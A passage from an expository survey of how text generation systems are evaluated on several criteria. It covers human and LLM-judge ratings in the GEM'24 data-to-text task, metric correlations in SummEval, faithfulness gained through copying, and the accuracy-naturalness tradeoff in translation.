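| SaarLST | language model with retrieved examples | 5.89 | 5.66 | 6.04 | 5.98 | 5.89 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | one language model writes parts, another merges them | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.85 | 5.78 | 5.70 |
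| DCU-NLG-PBN | fine-tuned language model | 5.43 | 5.31 | 5.79 | 5.75 | 5.57 |
| RDFpyrealb | hand-written rules | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.44 | 4.60 | 4.96 |
| OSU-CompLing | fine-tuned language model | 4.73 | 4.56 | 5.15 | 5.23 | 4.92 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | hand-written rules, then a small language model that rephrases | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.09 | 5.07 | 4.74 |

The seventh system, DCU-ADAPT-modPB, is missing because its team submitted no texts for the Wikidata inputs.

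RDFpyrealb generates text without a language model. It turns each triple into a statement, using the property to determine the verb phrase, and merges statements that share a subject or a predicate. OSU-CompLing is a fine-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its developers had GPT-4 write training texts, removed those that failed automatic checks, and trained it on the rest.

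The two systems' means differ by less than 0.05 on a seven-point scale, so they look equally good by their means alone. On the individual criteria, they differ by 0.63 to 0.84 points. RDFpyrealb is ahead on both faithfulness criteria, and OSU-CompLing is ahead on both language criteria. All four differences are statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

This contrast also held in all six test sets. Raters gave RDFpyrealb the higher scores for No-Omissions and No-Additions, and OSU-CompLing the higher scores for Grammaticality and Fluency. But each system had the higher mean on three of the six test sets. Which system leads on the mean also depends on which criteria the organisers included. RDFpyrealb would lead by 0.30 without Grammaticality, and OSU-CompLing would lead by 0.17 without No-Additions.

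The near-tie comes from giving faithfulness and language equal weight. Let w be the weight of faithfulness, taken as the average of the first two criteria, and 1 − w the weight of language, the average of the other two. The weighted scores are then

RDFpyrealb = 5.405w + 4.52(1 − w)

OSU-CompLing = 4.645w + 5.19(1 − w)

They are equal when w is about 0.47. A user who cares mostly about faithfulness should choose RDFpyrealb, and one who cares mostly about readable English should choose OSU-CompLing.

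A museum that generates text from its catalogue and has an editor polish it would probably do better with RDFpyrealb. The editor can fix a clumsy sentence without looking at the data, but has to compare the text with the data to notice a missing fact. OSU-CompLing would suit a website that displays the data next to the text, if readers use the text mainly as an easy introduction.

RDFpyrealb scored about the same for No-Omissions on factual (5.60), counterfactual (5.57) and fictional (5.54) inputs, while OSU-CompLing's score fell from 4.99 to 4.74 and then 4.47. A company with many newly invented product names would therefore have another reason to choose the rule-based RDFpyrealb. However, its rules work less well on unfamiliar properties. It scored lower on all four criteria for the Wikidata inputs than for the WebNLG ones, and its No-Additions score dropped from 5.47 to 5.00.

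Few users would have to choose between only OSU-CompLing and RDFpyrealb. DCU-NLG-PBN also uses a model with seven billion parameters, and it beat OSU-CompLing significantly on all four criteria. RDFpyrealb's only advantage over DCU-NLG-PBN is a small lead on omissions. But if OSU-CompLing and RDFpyrealb had been the only entries, as often happens when a paper compares a new system with one older one, the mean would have hidden almost all the important differences between them.

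### Smoother sentences with missing facts

DCU-NLG-Small generates a text with hand-written rules, then has T5-Base, a small language model, rephrase it to make the language less clumsy. Sedoc and colleagues compare it with RDFpyrealb, which has no rephrasing step. DCU-NLG-Small scored 0.65 higher for Grammaticality and 0.47 higher for Fluency, but 1.10 lower for No-Omissions and 0.93 lower for No-Additions. They conclude that improving the language made the texts less faithful to the data.

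This is plausible but not proven, because the two systems use different sets of rules. The best test would compare DCU-NLG-Small with and without the rephrasing. The organisers had both versions, but for the one without rephrasing they published only metric scores. With the original WebNLG reference texts, rephrasing raised BLEU from 40.6 to 51.4. METEOR, chrF++ (which compares short runs of characters as well as words) and BERTScore also rose. A developer who relied on these metrics would have seen a large improvement and no warning about lost or invented facts. The rise in BLEU was also to be expected, since Mille and colleagues mention that the team had used BLEU on WebNLG data when fine-tuning a component of the system.

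DCU-ADAPT-modPB, the only system to use a very large language model (GPT-4), has a different weakness. Raters of the WebNLG-based texts placed it first on three of the four criteria but only fifth of seven on omissions.

| WebNLG-based inputs | No-Omissions | No-Additions | Grammaticality | Fluency | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.33 | 5.62 | 6.21 | 6.12 | 5.82 |
| SaarLST | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.96 | 5.89 | 5.78 |

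DCU-ADAPT-modPB has a slightly higher mean score than SaarLST (the means are again computed here). It scores significantly higher in Grammaticality and Fluency, while SaarLST scores significantly higher in No-Omissions. SaarLST would have the higher mean if No-Omissions counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter.

The low score on omissions gave the developers a specific problem to look for. Before GPT-4 writes the text, a smaller model, Flan-T5, orders the triples and groups them into sentences. In *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025) inspected this step and found that Flan-T5 sometimes dropped triples, so GPT-4 never received them. They have not yet counted how often this happened, and other causes may contribute. But if Flan-T5 is the main cause, a better writing model would not help, and the team should replace or check the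 ordering step.

### A clear winner

SaarLST led the overall table on all four criteria, so it is alone on the Pareto front and would come first under any weighting. Its lead over DipInfo-UniTo on No-Additions was not significant, but DipInfo-UniTo was not better on any other criterion. The mean of the human ratings would have been enough for someone who only wanted to pick the best system.

The Spanish results were just as simple. Three teams submitted Spanish texts, and raters put OSU-CompLing first, DCU-NLG-PBN second and DCU-NLG-Small third on every criterion. (OSU-CompLing had a model fine-tuned for Spanish, while the other two teams translated their English output.)

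SaarLST searches the training data for examples with similar properties and puts them into a language model's prompt. In a later paper, *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*, Jobanputra and Demberg point out that an average of 5.89 for No-Omissions means the system sometimes failed to convey all the information. They call this a "reliability gap". Ranking first does not show whether the gap is small enough for a given use.

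### The same criteria with LLM judges

Sedoc and colleagues also had four LLMs judge the texts on the same four criteria: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. All four were fairly cheap even at the time. The prompt contained the same information as the instructions for people, including a reminder that faithfulness means agreement with the input, not with the real world. The three commercial models together cost less than $60 for all the English and Spanish texts.

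The judges' average scores put the six systems in much the same order as the human scores did. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.89 for Grammaticality and 0.94 for each of the other criteria. With six systems, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring systems. Agreement on individual texts was weaker, with correlations mostly between 0.4 and 0.5.

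The LLM judges gave much higher scores than people did, often the maximum of 7. SaarLST, for example, averaged 6.97 for Grammaticality from the LLM judges and 6.04 from people. With so many scores near the top of the scale, good systems were harder to tell apart. Across all the English results, Sedoc and colleagues counted 89 cases in which a system tied statistically with another under the LLM judges, and 73 under the human raters.

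The judges also tended to rank RDFpyrealb higher on faithfulness than people did. For omissions, the judges put it in the top group with SaarLST, while people put it in the second group with DipInfo-UniTo. This may be because clumsy language lowered people's ratings of faithfulness.

The judges' average, by contrast, favours OSU-CompLing. The table shows RDFpyrealb's score minus OSU-CompLing's, calculated from the overall results.

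| RDFpyrealb minus OSU-CompLing | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| No-Omissions | +0.84 | +0.59 |
| No-Additions | +0.68 | +0.13 |
| Grammaticality | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Fluency | −0.63 | −0.97 |
| Mean | +0.045 | −0.28 |

The judges agreed with people about which system was better on each criterion, but they gave OSU-CompLing such high marks for faithfulness that RDFpyrealb's lead there was small. They still marked RDFpyrealb down heavily for clumsy language. Language therefore had more influence on the average, although each criterion counted for a quarter. For RDFpyrealb to come out ahead, faithfulness would need a weight of about 72 percent with the judges' scores, compared with 47 percent with the human ratings.

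Each of the four models separately gave RDFpyrealb higher scores than OSU-CompLing on both faithfulness criteria and lower scores on both language criteria, so the pattern does not come from one unusual judge. Each model also gave OSU-CompLing the higher mean. People therefore agreed with all four models on the strengths of the two systems, but disagreed with them on the average.

### What the metrics had shown a year earlier

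When Mille and colleagues published the metric scores in 2024, they noted that all the systems seemed to do worse on the Wikidata inputs and on the counterfactual and fictional ones. The human ratings only partly support this. On the Wikidata inputs, only the two mainly rule-based systems were rated clearly lower. DipInfo-UniTo's BLEU score fell from 32.3 on the factual WebNLG inputs to 27.2 on the factual Wikidata inputs, but people rated its Wikidata texts higher on all four criteria.

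By contrast, most metric scores were surprisingly high on the counterfactual Wikidata inputs. DCU-NLG-PBN's BLEU rose from 24.0 on the factual version to 30.3, but people rated its counterfactual texts lower than its factual ones on every criterion. The same was true of nearly all the other systems. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the quality of the reference texts for one or both of these test sets. The organisers had planned to collect references more carefully, but that work ran late, so at the last minute they asked crowdworkers for one text per input.

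The choice of references also affected how the systems compared. For the factual WebNLG inputs, Mille and colleagues calculated BLEU twice on the same 180 outputs per system, once with a reference from the original WebNLG data and once with a new one. The table also shows the human scores for the same texts, with each pair of criteria averaged.

| System | BLEU, WebNLG references | BLEU, new references | Faithfulness, people | Language, people |
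|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 25.6 | 29.7 | 5.70 | 6.03 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 28.3 | 30.8 | 5.62 | 6.34 |
| RDFpyrealb | 26.3 | 26.4 | 5.58 | 4.61 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 32.5 | 29.1 | 5.53 | 6.08 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 30.5 | 32.3 | 5.52 | 5.95 |
| OSU-CompLing | 27.0 | 30.0 | 4.92 | 5.60 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 29.2 | 27.0 | 4.87 | 5.51 |

People rated SaarLST the most faithful system and DCU-NLG-Small the least faithful, but with the WebNLG references, SaarLST had the lowest BLEU score of all seven systems and DCU-NLG-Small had the third highest. With the new references and no change to the systems, SaarLST rose to fourth and DCU-NLG-Small fell to sixth.

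People also rated a sample of the human-written WebNLG texts, which averaged only 5.10 for faithfulness and 5.42 for language. SaarLST, DCU-NLG-PBN and DipInfo-UniTo scored significantly higher than these texts on all four criteria. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the constraints on the original writers made the texts less natural. A system that improves on such references can lose BLEU points for doing so, as SumTime did with "by midnight".

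Over all six test sets with the new references, choosing the system with the highest average BLEU or METEOR would have meant choosing a good system or the best one. DipInfo-UniTo had the highest average BLEU and came second on every criterion in the human evaluation. SaarLST had the highest average METEOR.

The metrics were less helpful for distinguishing faithfulness from language quality. Sedoc and colleagues report that METEOR and chrF++ had significant rank correlations with Grammaticality and Fluency, and that BLEU correlated clearly better with these two criteria than with the faithfulness criteria. They expected this of BLEU but not of BERTScore, which showed the same pattern. BLEU and BERTScore ranked the six systems identically.

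These correlations depend on a single system, RDFpyrealb. Without it, the other five systems come in the same order on all four human criteria, so any metric would have the same rank correlation with each criterion. Whether a metric appears to follow language or faithfulness therefore depends on where RDFpyrealb ranks on it. People ranked RDFpyrealb third for omissions, fourth for additions and last for both language criteria. It also comes last on BLEU and BERTScore, averaged over the test sets. As a result, BLEU's rank correlation, calculated from these averages, is 0.83 with Fluency but only 0.66 with No-Additions and 0.43 with No-Omissions.

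METEOR ranked RDFpyrealb fifth, just below OSU-CompLing. With this ranking, METEOR has a correlation of 0.94 with both No-Additions and Fluency. Moving one system up or down a place changes these correlations so much that they don't show that METEOR measures both criteria well. The GEM task has thousands of ratings per criterion, enough to show that RDFpyrealb and OSU-CompLing have opposite strengths. But it has only six systems for testing which criterion a metric reflects, and only one of them is much better on one kind of criterion than on the other.

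## News summaries: when a metric seems to measure a criterion but follows another

The GEM task had too few systems to show which criterion a metric follows, but news summarisation allows a better test. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate 17 systems on four criteria and compared the ratings with 34 automatic scores. Other researchers have since used the same data to check whether metrics that correlate with a criterion actually measure it, and found that they often don't.

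### Seventeen systems and four criteria

The benchmark uses 100 random articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with human-written bullet-point summaries. Each of the 17 systems summarised every article, producing 1,700 summaries. Four systems copy whole sentences from the article. The other 13, which date from 2017 to 2019, write their own text, although many also copy a lot.

The experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. Coherence is how well the sentences build on each other to form an organised whole, while fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting. Consistency means that the article supports every statement in the summary, so it measures faithfulness and does not penalise omissions. Relevance means that the summary contains the important information and nothing redundant.

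The three experts had all written about summarisation, but their initial agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then reviewed the scores that stood out from their colleagues' scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise may be conformity, since they could see each other's scores during the review.

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
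|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| LEAD-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| GPT-2, not trained on summaries | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
| NEUSUM | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| Improve-abs | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

Coherence and consistency ratings rank NEUSUM and GPT-2 in opposite orders. NEUSUM copies sentences from different parts of the article, so its summaries rarely contain false statements, but the sentences don't fit together well. GPT-2's summaries are more connected but contain far more errors. The two ratings give opposite orders for 49 of the 136 pairs of systems, or 36 percent. Many of these reversals depend on tiny differences, though, because 12 of the 17 systems scored between 4.82 and 4.99 for consistency.

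LEAD-3 copies the first three sentences of the article. It beats Improve-abs by at least a point on three criteria and by 0.99 on relevance. But Improve-abs scores higher on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest word sequence that two texts share, with 0.373 against 0.361 for LEAD-3.

### A different best metric for each criterion

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement between metrics and experts with Kendall's rank correlation:

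τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is pairwise accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The table shows the metrics that did best on at least one criterion, along with ROUGE-1 and three simple statistics not designed to measure quality.

| Automatic score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHRF (shared runs of characters) | **0.40** | 0.53 | 0.46 | **0.59** |
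| ROUGE-3 (shared three-word runs) | 0.22 | **0.71** | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | **0.61** | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Share of three-word runs not in the article | 0.03 | −0.57 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

ROUGE-3 puts 116 of the 136 pairs in the same order as the consistency ratings, but only 83 in the same order as the coherence ratings. Guessing would match about 68 in either case. A researcher who wanted one metric per criterion might therefore choose ROUGE-3 for consistency, METEOR for fluency and CHRF for the other two criteria.

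Some of these metrics probably do not measure the criteria they correlate with. ROUGE-1 correlates with fluency at 0.52, even though it ignores word order and a summary would get the same score with its words scrambled. Longer summaries tend to have higher consistency, although each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. The average length of copied passages correlates with consistency almost as strongly as ROUGE-3 does, but it involves no fact-checking.

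### How a metric gets credit for a criterion it ignores

Among the weather forecasts with the same content, a metric that followed only clarity would still have correlated with accuracy. Similarly, a metric that responds only to important content will rank BART above Improve-abs, which is also the correct order for coherence because BART's summaries are much better organised. The same is true of many other pairs of systems, because teams that improve a system tend to improve several things at once. Relevance is then a confounder, which makes the metric's correlation with coherence spurious.

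The criteria in SummEval correlate strongly enough for a metric that follows one criterion to seem to measure another. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts' relevance ratings have a Kendall correlation of 0.69 with their ratings of coherence, 0.61 with fluency, and 0.41 with consistency.

A partial correlation estimates what is left once the confounder is taken out. For a metric M, a criterion C and a possible confounder R, it is

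τ(M,C given R) = (τ(M,C) − τ(M,R) × τ(R,C)) / √((1 − τ(M,R)²) × (1 − τ(R,C)²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect if the metric followed only R. Applying the formula to the published SummEval figures gives the following values for the best metric on each criterion.

| Metric and criterion | Correlation | Expected from relevance alone | With relevance taken out |
|---|---|---|---|
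| CHRF and coherence | 0.40 | 0.59 × 0.69 = 0.41 | about 0 |
| METEOR and fluency | 0.61 | 0.43 × 0.61 = 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-3 and consistency | 0.71 | 0.35 × 0.41 = 0.14 | 0.66 |

So the metric that correlates best with coherence may not measure it at all. The other two correlations mostly remain, but this doesn't prove that METEOR measures fluency or that ROUGE-3 measures consistency, because the formula removes only one confounder and there may be others the experts never rated.

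### Summaries damaged on purpose

Ernst and colleagues also tested the metrics more directly by damaging summaries in ways that should hurt one criterion and have little effect on the others. They shuffled the sentences to damage coherence. To damage fluency, they reduced every verb to its dictionary form, producing text such as "Paul Merson have restart his row with Andros Townsend". To damage consistency, they replaced people's names with other names from the same article, such as Paul Merson's with Roy Hodgson's.

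They damaged one system's summaries at a time and scored them with the best metric for that criterion. Then they checked whether the system had fallen below any that had originally scored significantly lower. This happened to none of the 17 systems with shuffled sentences and broken verbs, but to two with swapped names.

This is unsurprising given how the metrics work. Shuffling whole sentences changes only the character sequences that cross a sentence boundary, so the CHRF score hardly changes. METEOR matches words by their stems, so "restart" still matches "restarted". Replacing a one-word name changes at most three of the three-word sequences that ROUGE-3 counts, even if it badly distorts the story.

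The test assumes that people would have rated the damaged systems lower. Ernst and colleagues checked this with three pairs of systems per criterion and 20 articles per pair, comparing each damaged system with one that the metric had ranked at least six places lower. With broken verbs, people preferred the undamaged summary every time. With shuffled sentences, the only judge, who was one of the researchers, preferred it for 65 to 80 percent of the articles. With swapped names, the figures for the three pairs were 50, 60 and 75 percent. Ernst and colleagues count all nine damaged systems as downgraded, but 50 percent is a tie, and 60 percent is only 12 articles out of 20, which could easily be chance. The case against METEOR as a measure of fluency is therefore much stronger than the case against ROUGE-3 as a measure of consistency.

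### Comparing summaries of equal relevance

The damage test shows that a metric misses a fault, but not why it correlated with the criterion. To find out, Ernst and colleagues sorted all 1,700 summaries into five groups by their relevance rating, rounded to a whole number. Relevance hardly varies within a group, so it can't explain a metric's agreement with the coherence ratings there. They calculated each metric's correlation inside every group, averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight, and compared the average with the correlation over all the summaries. They then repeated the procedure for the other three criteria.

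The table covers the metrics designed to measure relevance, including BLEU, METEOR and the versions of ROUGE. It shows the change in the typical metric's correlation, which nearly always fell.

| Correlation with | Relevance held steady | Coherence held steady | Consistency held steady | Fluency held steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 82% | – | 20% | 20% |
| Consistency | 66% | 25% | – | 30% |
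| Fluency | 72% | 50% | 62% | – |
| Relevance | – | 18% | 15% | 8% |

Only the correlation with relevance remained no matter which other criterion was held constant. Simpler statistics also kept most of their correlation with a particular criterion. The share of repeated phrases in a summary is a rough sign of poor coherence, and its correlation with coherence changed by no more than 18 percent. The share of phrases that don't occur in the article kept most of its negative correlation with consistency.

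ROUGE-3's correlation with consistency fell by 52 percent, while SUPERT's fell by only 28 percent. SUPERT compares the summary with important sentences from the article instead of with a reference summary. A metric that uses the article can, at least in principle, detect when a summary contradicts it.

The table probably exaggerates how robust the relevance correlations are. Most systems scored almost 5 for consistency and fluency, so sorting by either criterion leaves most of the summaries in one large group and changes little. Coherence varied much more, so the 18 percent in that column is better evidence. An invented claim is not important content from the article, so raters might reasonably mark a summary down for relevance as well as consistency if it contains one. Holding relevance steady would then hide some of a metric's real ability to detect inventions. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge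 that they tested only SummEval and that other factors could explain the correlations among the criteria.

### Faithfulness gained by copying

One such factor is copying. A system that copies sentences from the article will rarely contradict it, and all four copying systems, including LEAD-3 and NEUSUM, scored at least 4.97 for consistency. Copying also produces long runs of words that can match a reference. Fabbri and colleagues suggested copying as a reason for the surprisingly high correlations with consistency, since most of the systems they tested did little rewording.

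Users often want summaries that reword the article, for instance to fit several facts into one headline. However, *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors became more frequent as systems copied less and wrote more new sentences. When a system's faithfulness score rises, the system may therefore have become more accurate, or it may only be copying more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, devised a way to tell these apart. They measured copying mainly by the share of a summary's words that come from the source. They used the news dataset Gigaword, where the task is to write an article's headline from its first sentence. They divided the training examples into four groups by how much the human-written headlines copied, then trained the same language model, BART, separately on each group. None of these four control models was specially trained to be faithful,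 so the differences among them show how much faithfulness a system can gain through copying alone.

For each model, three people judged whether each headline was faithful across 200 articles. Plotting the four controls gives a curve. A system has improved what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it lies above that curve. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume straight lines between neighbouring controls.

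| Model | Words from the source | Judged faithful | Controls at the same level of copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.3% | 71.8% | | |
| Control 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | | |
| Control 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | | |
| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.9% | 89.2% | | |
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
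| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE are earlier methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and DAE trains the model only on words that a fact-checking program accepts. Both beat ordinary BART by at least three points, but neither lies above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra copying.

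The paper's figures only partly support this. Loss Truncation copied 3.4 points more than ordinary BART. On the curve, that much extra copying corresponds to a gain of about 0.6 points in faithfulness, but the actual gain was 3.8. A more accurate interpretation is that ordinary BART was unusually unfaithful for the amount it copied, and the two methods brought it up to about the level of the controls. With 200 headlines per model, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

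Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes the headlines from all four controls and picks the most reworded one that a trained classifier labels faithful. Its headlines were about as faithful as ordinary BART's but copied far less, a difference that a faithfulness score alone would not have shown. When human judgements replaced the classifier, 98 percent of the headlines were faithful and only 63.6 percent of their words came from the source. Headlines can therefore be reworded with little loss of faithfulness if something can reliably detect the unfaithful ones.

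Automatic checks of faithfulness can have the same bias. Ladhak and colleagues ran three on the controls and ordinary BART, and all three tended to give higher scores to models that copied more. People also found those models more faithful, so the scores were not necessarily wrong. But a developer couldn't tell from them whether a model had become better at rewording.

### Do current language models still differ in this way?

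The systems in SummEval are long outdated. Modern language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, but they still differ in what they leave out and what they get wrong. For *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people checked summaries sentence by sentence for errors and marked which of the source's key facts each summary covered. On English news, an older BART model scored 93.9 percent for faithfulness but covered only 33 percent of the key facts. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, scored 87.7 percent for faithfulness and covered 52 percent of the key facts. The better choice between them depends on whether the reader needs a safe one-line alert or a briefing.

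Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models that were current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowdworkers rated the summaries on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Averaged over five data sets, the human summaries beat every model on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human summaries on coherence. A smaller comparison on news articles showed the same split between content and coherence.

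Liu and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier studies, which often asked for one overall preference, found models as good as people. It can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and placed the human one above each model's 66 to 90 percent of the time.

The five models also scored each other's summaries, and two current systems form a discordant pair in these scores. The table shows how far each fell below the human summaries, excluding the scores models gave their own summaries.

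| Human score minus model score | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.18 |

The means are practically equal, but GPT-5.4 did better on content and Claude Opus 4.6 on form. The means exclude the scores each model gave itself, so the two models had slightly different panels of judges. When all five judges are counted for both models, the means are still nearly equal and each model keeps its advantages, but these shrink to between 0.03 and 0.09. The pattern may be real, but it is too small to base a purchase on.

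Older metrics do little to show such differences. On the English news summaries that Min and colleagues studied, ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.51 with conciseness, 0.03 with coverage of key facts and −0.16 with faithfulness. In SummEval, it correlated at 0.53 with consistency. The last two figures are not strictly comparable, since SummEval's is a rank correlation between whole systems, but we would expect this contrast if ROUGE had only seemed to measure faithfulness.

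Metrics built to check faithfulness can also perform poorly. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested programs that estimate whether a source supports a summary, using clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three models' scores overlapped heavily. On 51 summaries that people had also rated, the best of the three automatic scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at only 0.30. The correlations were weakest for unsupported claims, which these programs are meant to detect.

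LLM judges do better, and in Liu and colleagues' study they rated human summaries higher on content, as people did. But when a judge is asked about one criterion, another may affect its score. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 was supposed to rate only the relevance of a summary but marked it down partly for being "somewhat disjointed", which is a matter of coherence.

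They measured this effect on SummEval with a method similar to that of Ernst and colleagues. They split summaries with the same expert consistency rating into two halves, one whose other ratings were close to it and one whose other ratings were very different. A judge that responded only to consistency should agree with the experts about equally well in both halves. For judges that wrote a short analysis and then gave a score, the correlation with the experts differed between the halves by 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the language model. When the same models instead split each summary into single claims and checked every claim against the article, the difference was 0.05 to 0.06 and not statistically significant.

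*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), an analysis of papers from 2020 to 2025, found that researchers mostly chose their metrics and criteria independently of each other and used whatever was common in the field. One exception was FactCC, a metric that checks factual consistency. Summarisation papers used it almost only alongside a criterion of factual truth.

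## Translation systems: why accuracy and naturalness pull apart

Summarisation systems that copied more of the article tended to be more faithful but reworded less. Translation systems can't copy the source, but they face a related conflict between keeping every detail and sounding natural in the target language. The studies of forecasts, database facts and summaries could not show whether a better system would have avoided the conflict. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that even the best possible translation system could not avoid it. If they are right, discordant pairs will remain common among good systems, and progress alone will not make a single score sufficient.

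### From two criteria to one score, and partly back

Evaluators of machine translation began with two criteria. In 1966 the ALPAC project, a review for the US government, assessed "intelligibility" and "fidelity". In 1993 DARPA, the US defence research agency, used "adequacy" and "fluency", and so did WMT in its first human evaluations. By 2008 WMT had switched to asking raters which of several translations were better, and by 2016 its raters gave each segment one score.

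Flamich and colleagues offer two reasons for the change. Neither criterion had a precise, widely accepted definition, which made it hard to write instructions for raters. Developers also got fluent translations when they tuned their systems only for closeness to a reference, so a separate check on fluency seemed unnecessary. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) also report a common belief that the two criteria are so strongly correlated that raters can hardly tell them apart.

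MQM's error categories have partly restored the distinction between accuracy and naturalness. Shayegh and Kazemi describe MQM as the established standard for testing metrics at WMT. But MQM annotation costs much more than one rating per segment, and WMT has it for only some language pairs. The official human ranking of translation systems in 2024 still came from a protocol that ends in one score per segment.

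### How marked errors become two scores

MQM annotators label errors by category instead of rating adequacy or fluency directly. Researchers sort the categories under those two headings afterwards. Flamich and colleagues put omissions, additions, mistranslations, wrong gender and leftover source-language words under adequacy. They put grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, awkward style and wrong currency or time formats under fluency. They ignored errors that annotators had labelled "other" or blamed on the source text.

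Suppose one translation has a major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases, and another has a major grammar error and two minor mistranslations. If a major error counts for five points and a minor error for one, both have a total penalty of 7. The first translation loses 5 points for adequacy and 2 for fluency, while the second loses 2 for adequacy and 5 for fluency. Like B and C in the invented example, they have the same total but different scores on each criterion.

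Some errors could count against either accuracy or fluency. If a translated medical report has "heart attack" where a doctor would write "myocardial infarction", the meaning is correct but the wording is wrong for the context. Flamich and colleagues count such terminology errors as fluency errors in their English–German and Japanese–Chinese data, while Lim and colleagues count them as accuracy errors. For English–Spanish, where the annotators used a different list of categories, Flamich and colleagues also put "wrong term" under accuracy. The total penalty is the same either way, but a system that makes many terminology errors will lose points for accuracy in one analysis and for fluency in the other.

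How much each of the two criteria affects the ranking by total penalty also depends on which systems are compared. Shayegh and Kazemi explain that the ranking mostly follows whichever criterion varies more across the systems. If all the systems write equally well and differ in how much they mistranslate, the total is practically an adequacy score.

### Accuracy and naturalness as quantities

Flamich and colleagues adapted their theory from work on image restoration, where researchers had found a similar conflict between staying close to the original image and producing one that looks real. They define accuracy as closeness to the source text, to a reference translation or to both. Let Δ be a function that measures how far a translation is from these in meaning. Then

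accuracy = −(average of Δ over everything the system translates)

BLEU, COMET and MetricX all measure accuracy in this sense, as do metrics that compare a translation only with its source. Flamich and colleagues acknowledge that metrics trained on human ratings are also sensitive to fluency, but these metrics still score a translation by comparing it with the source, a reference or both.

Naturalness, by contrast, involves no source and no reference translation. Imagine one pile of all the English texts that a system produces and another of texts that people wrote in English. The system is perfectly natural if no reader could reliably tell the piles apart. For imperfect systems,

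naturalness = −D(the system's output, ordinary text in the language)

where D is a statistical distance that is zero only if the two piles follow the same distribution. A program that ignored its input and printed random sentences from English newspapers would be perfectly natural by this definition, and useless.

Accuracy and naturalness conflict in translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. Japanese honorifics raise the same problem on a larger scale, because an English translation that spelled out every social relation they express would sound very strange.

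The example also helps explain why Flamich and colleagues define naturalness for a system rather than a sentence. English speakers occasionally write "my female teacher", so a single use doesn't show that a system's output is unnatural. But a system that wrote it for every "Lehrerin" would use the phrase far more often than English speakers do, and a reader who saw all its translations could notice. Leaving out the teacher's gender in one sentence may not matter much in a longer text. If the next sentence begins with "She", the reader learns that the teacher is a woman without the odd phrasing.

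### The curve that never rises

The central object of the theory is a function that gives the best accuracy available at each level of naturalness:

A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N

Flamich and colleagues prove that A(N) never rises as N increases. If D is also convex in the system's output, meaning that a mixture of two systems is never further from ordinary text than the average of their two distances, then A(N) is concave. With naturalness on the horizontal axis, the curve then falls more and more steeply.

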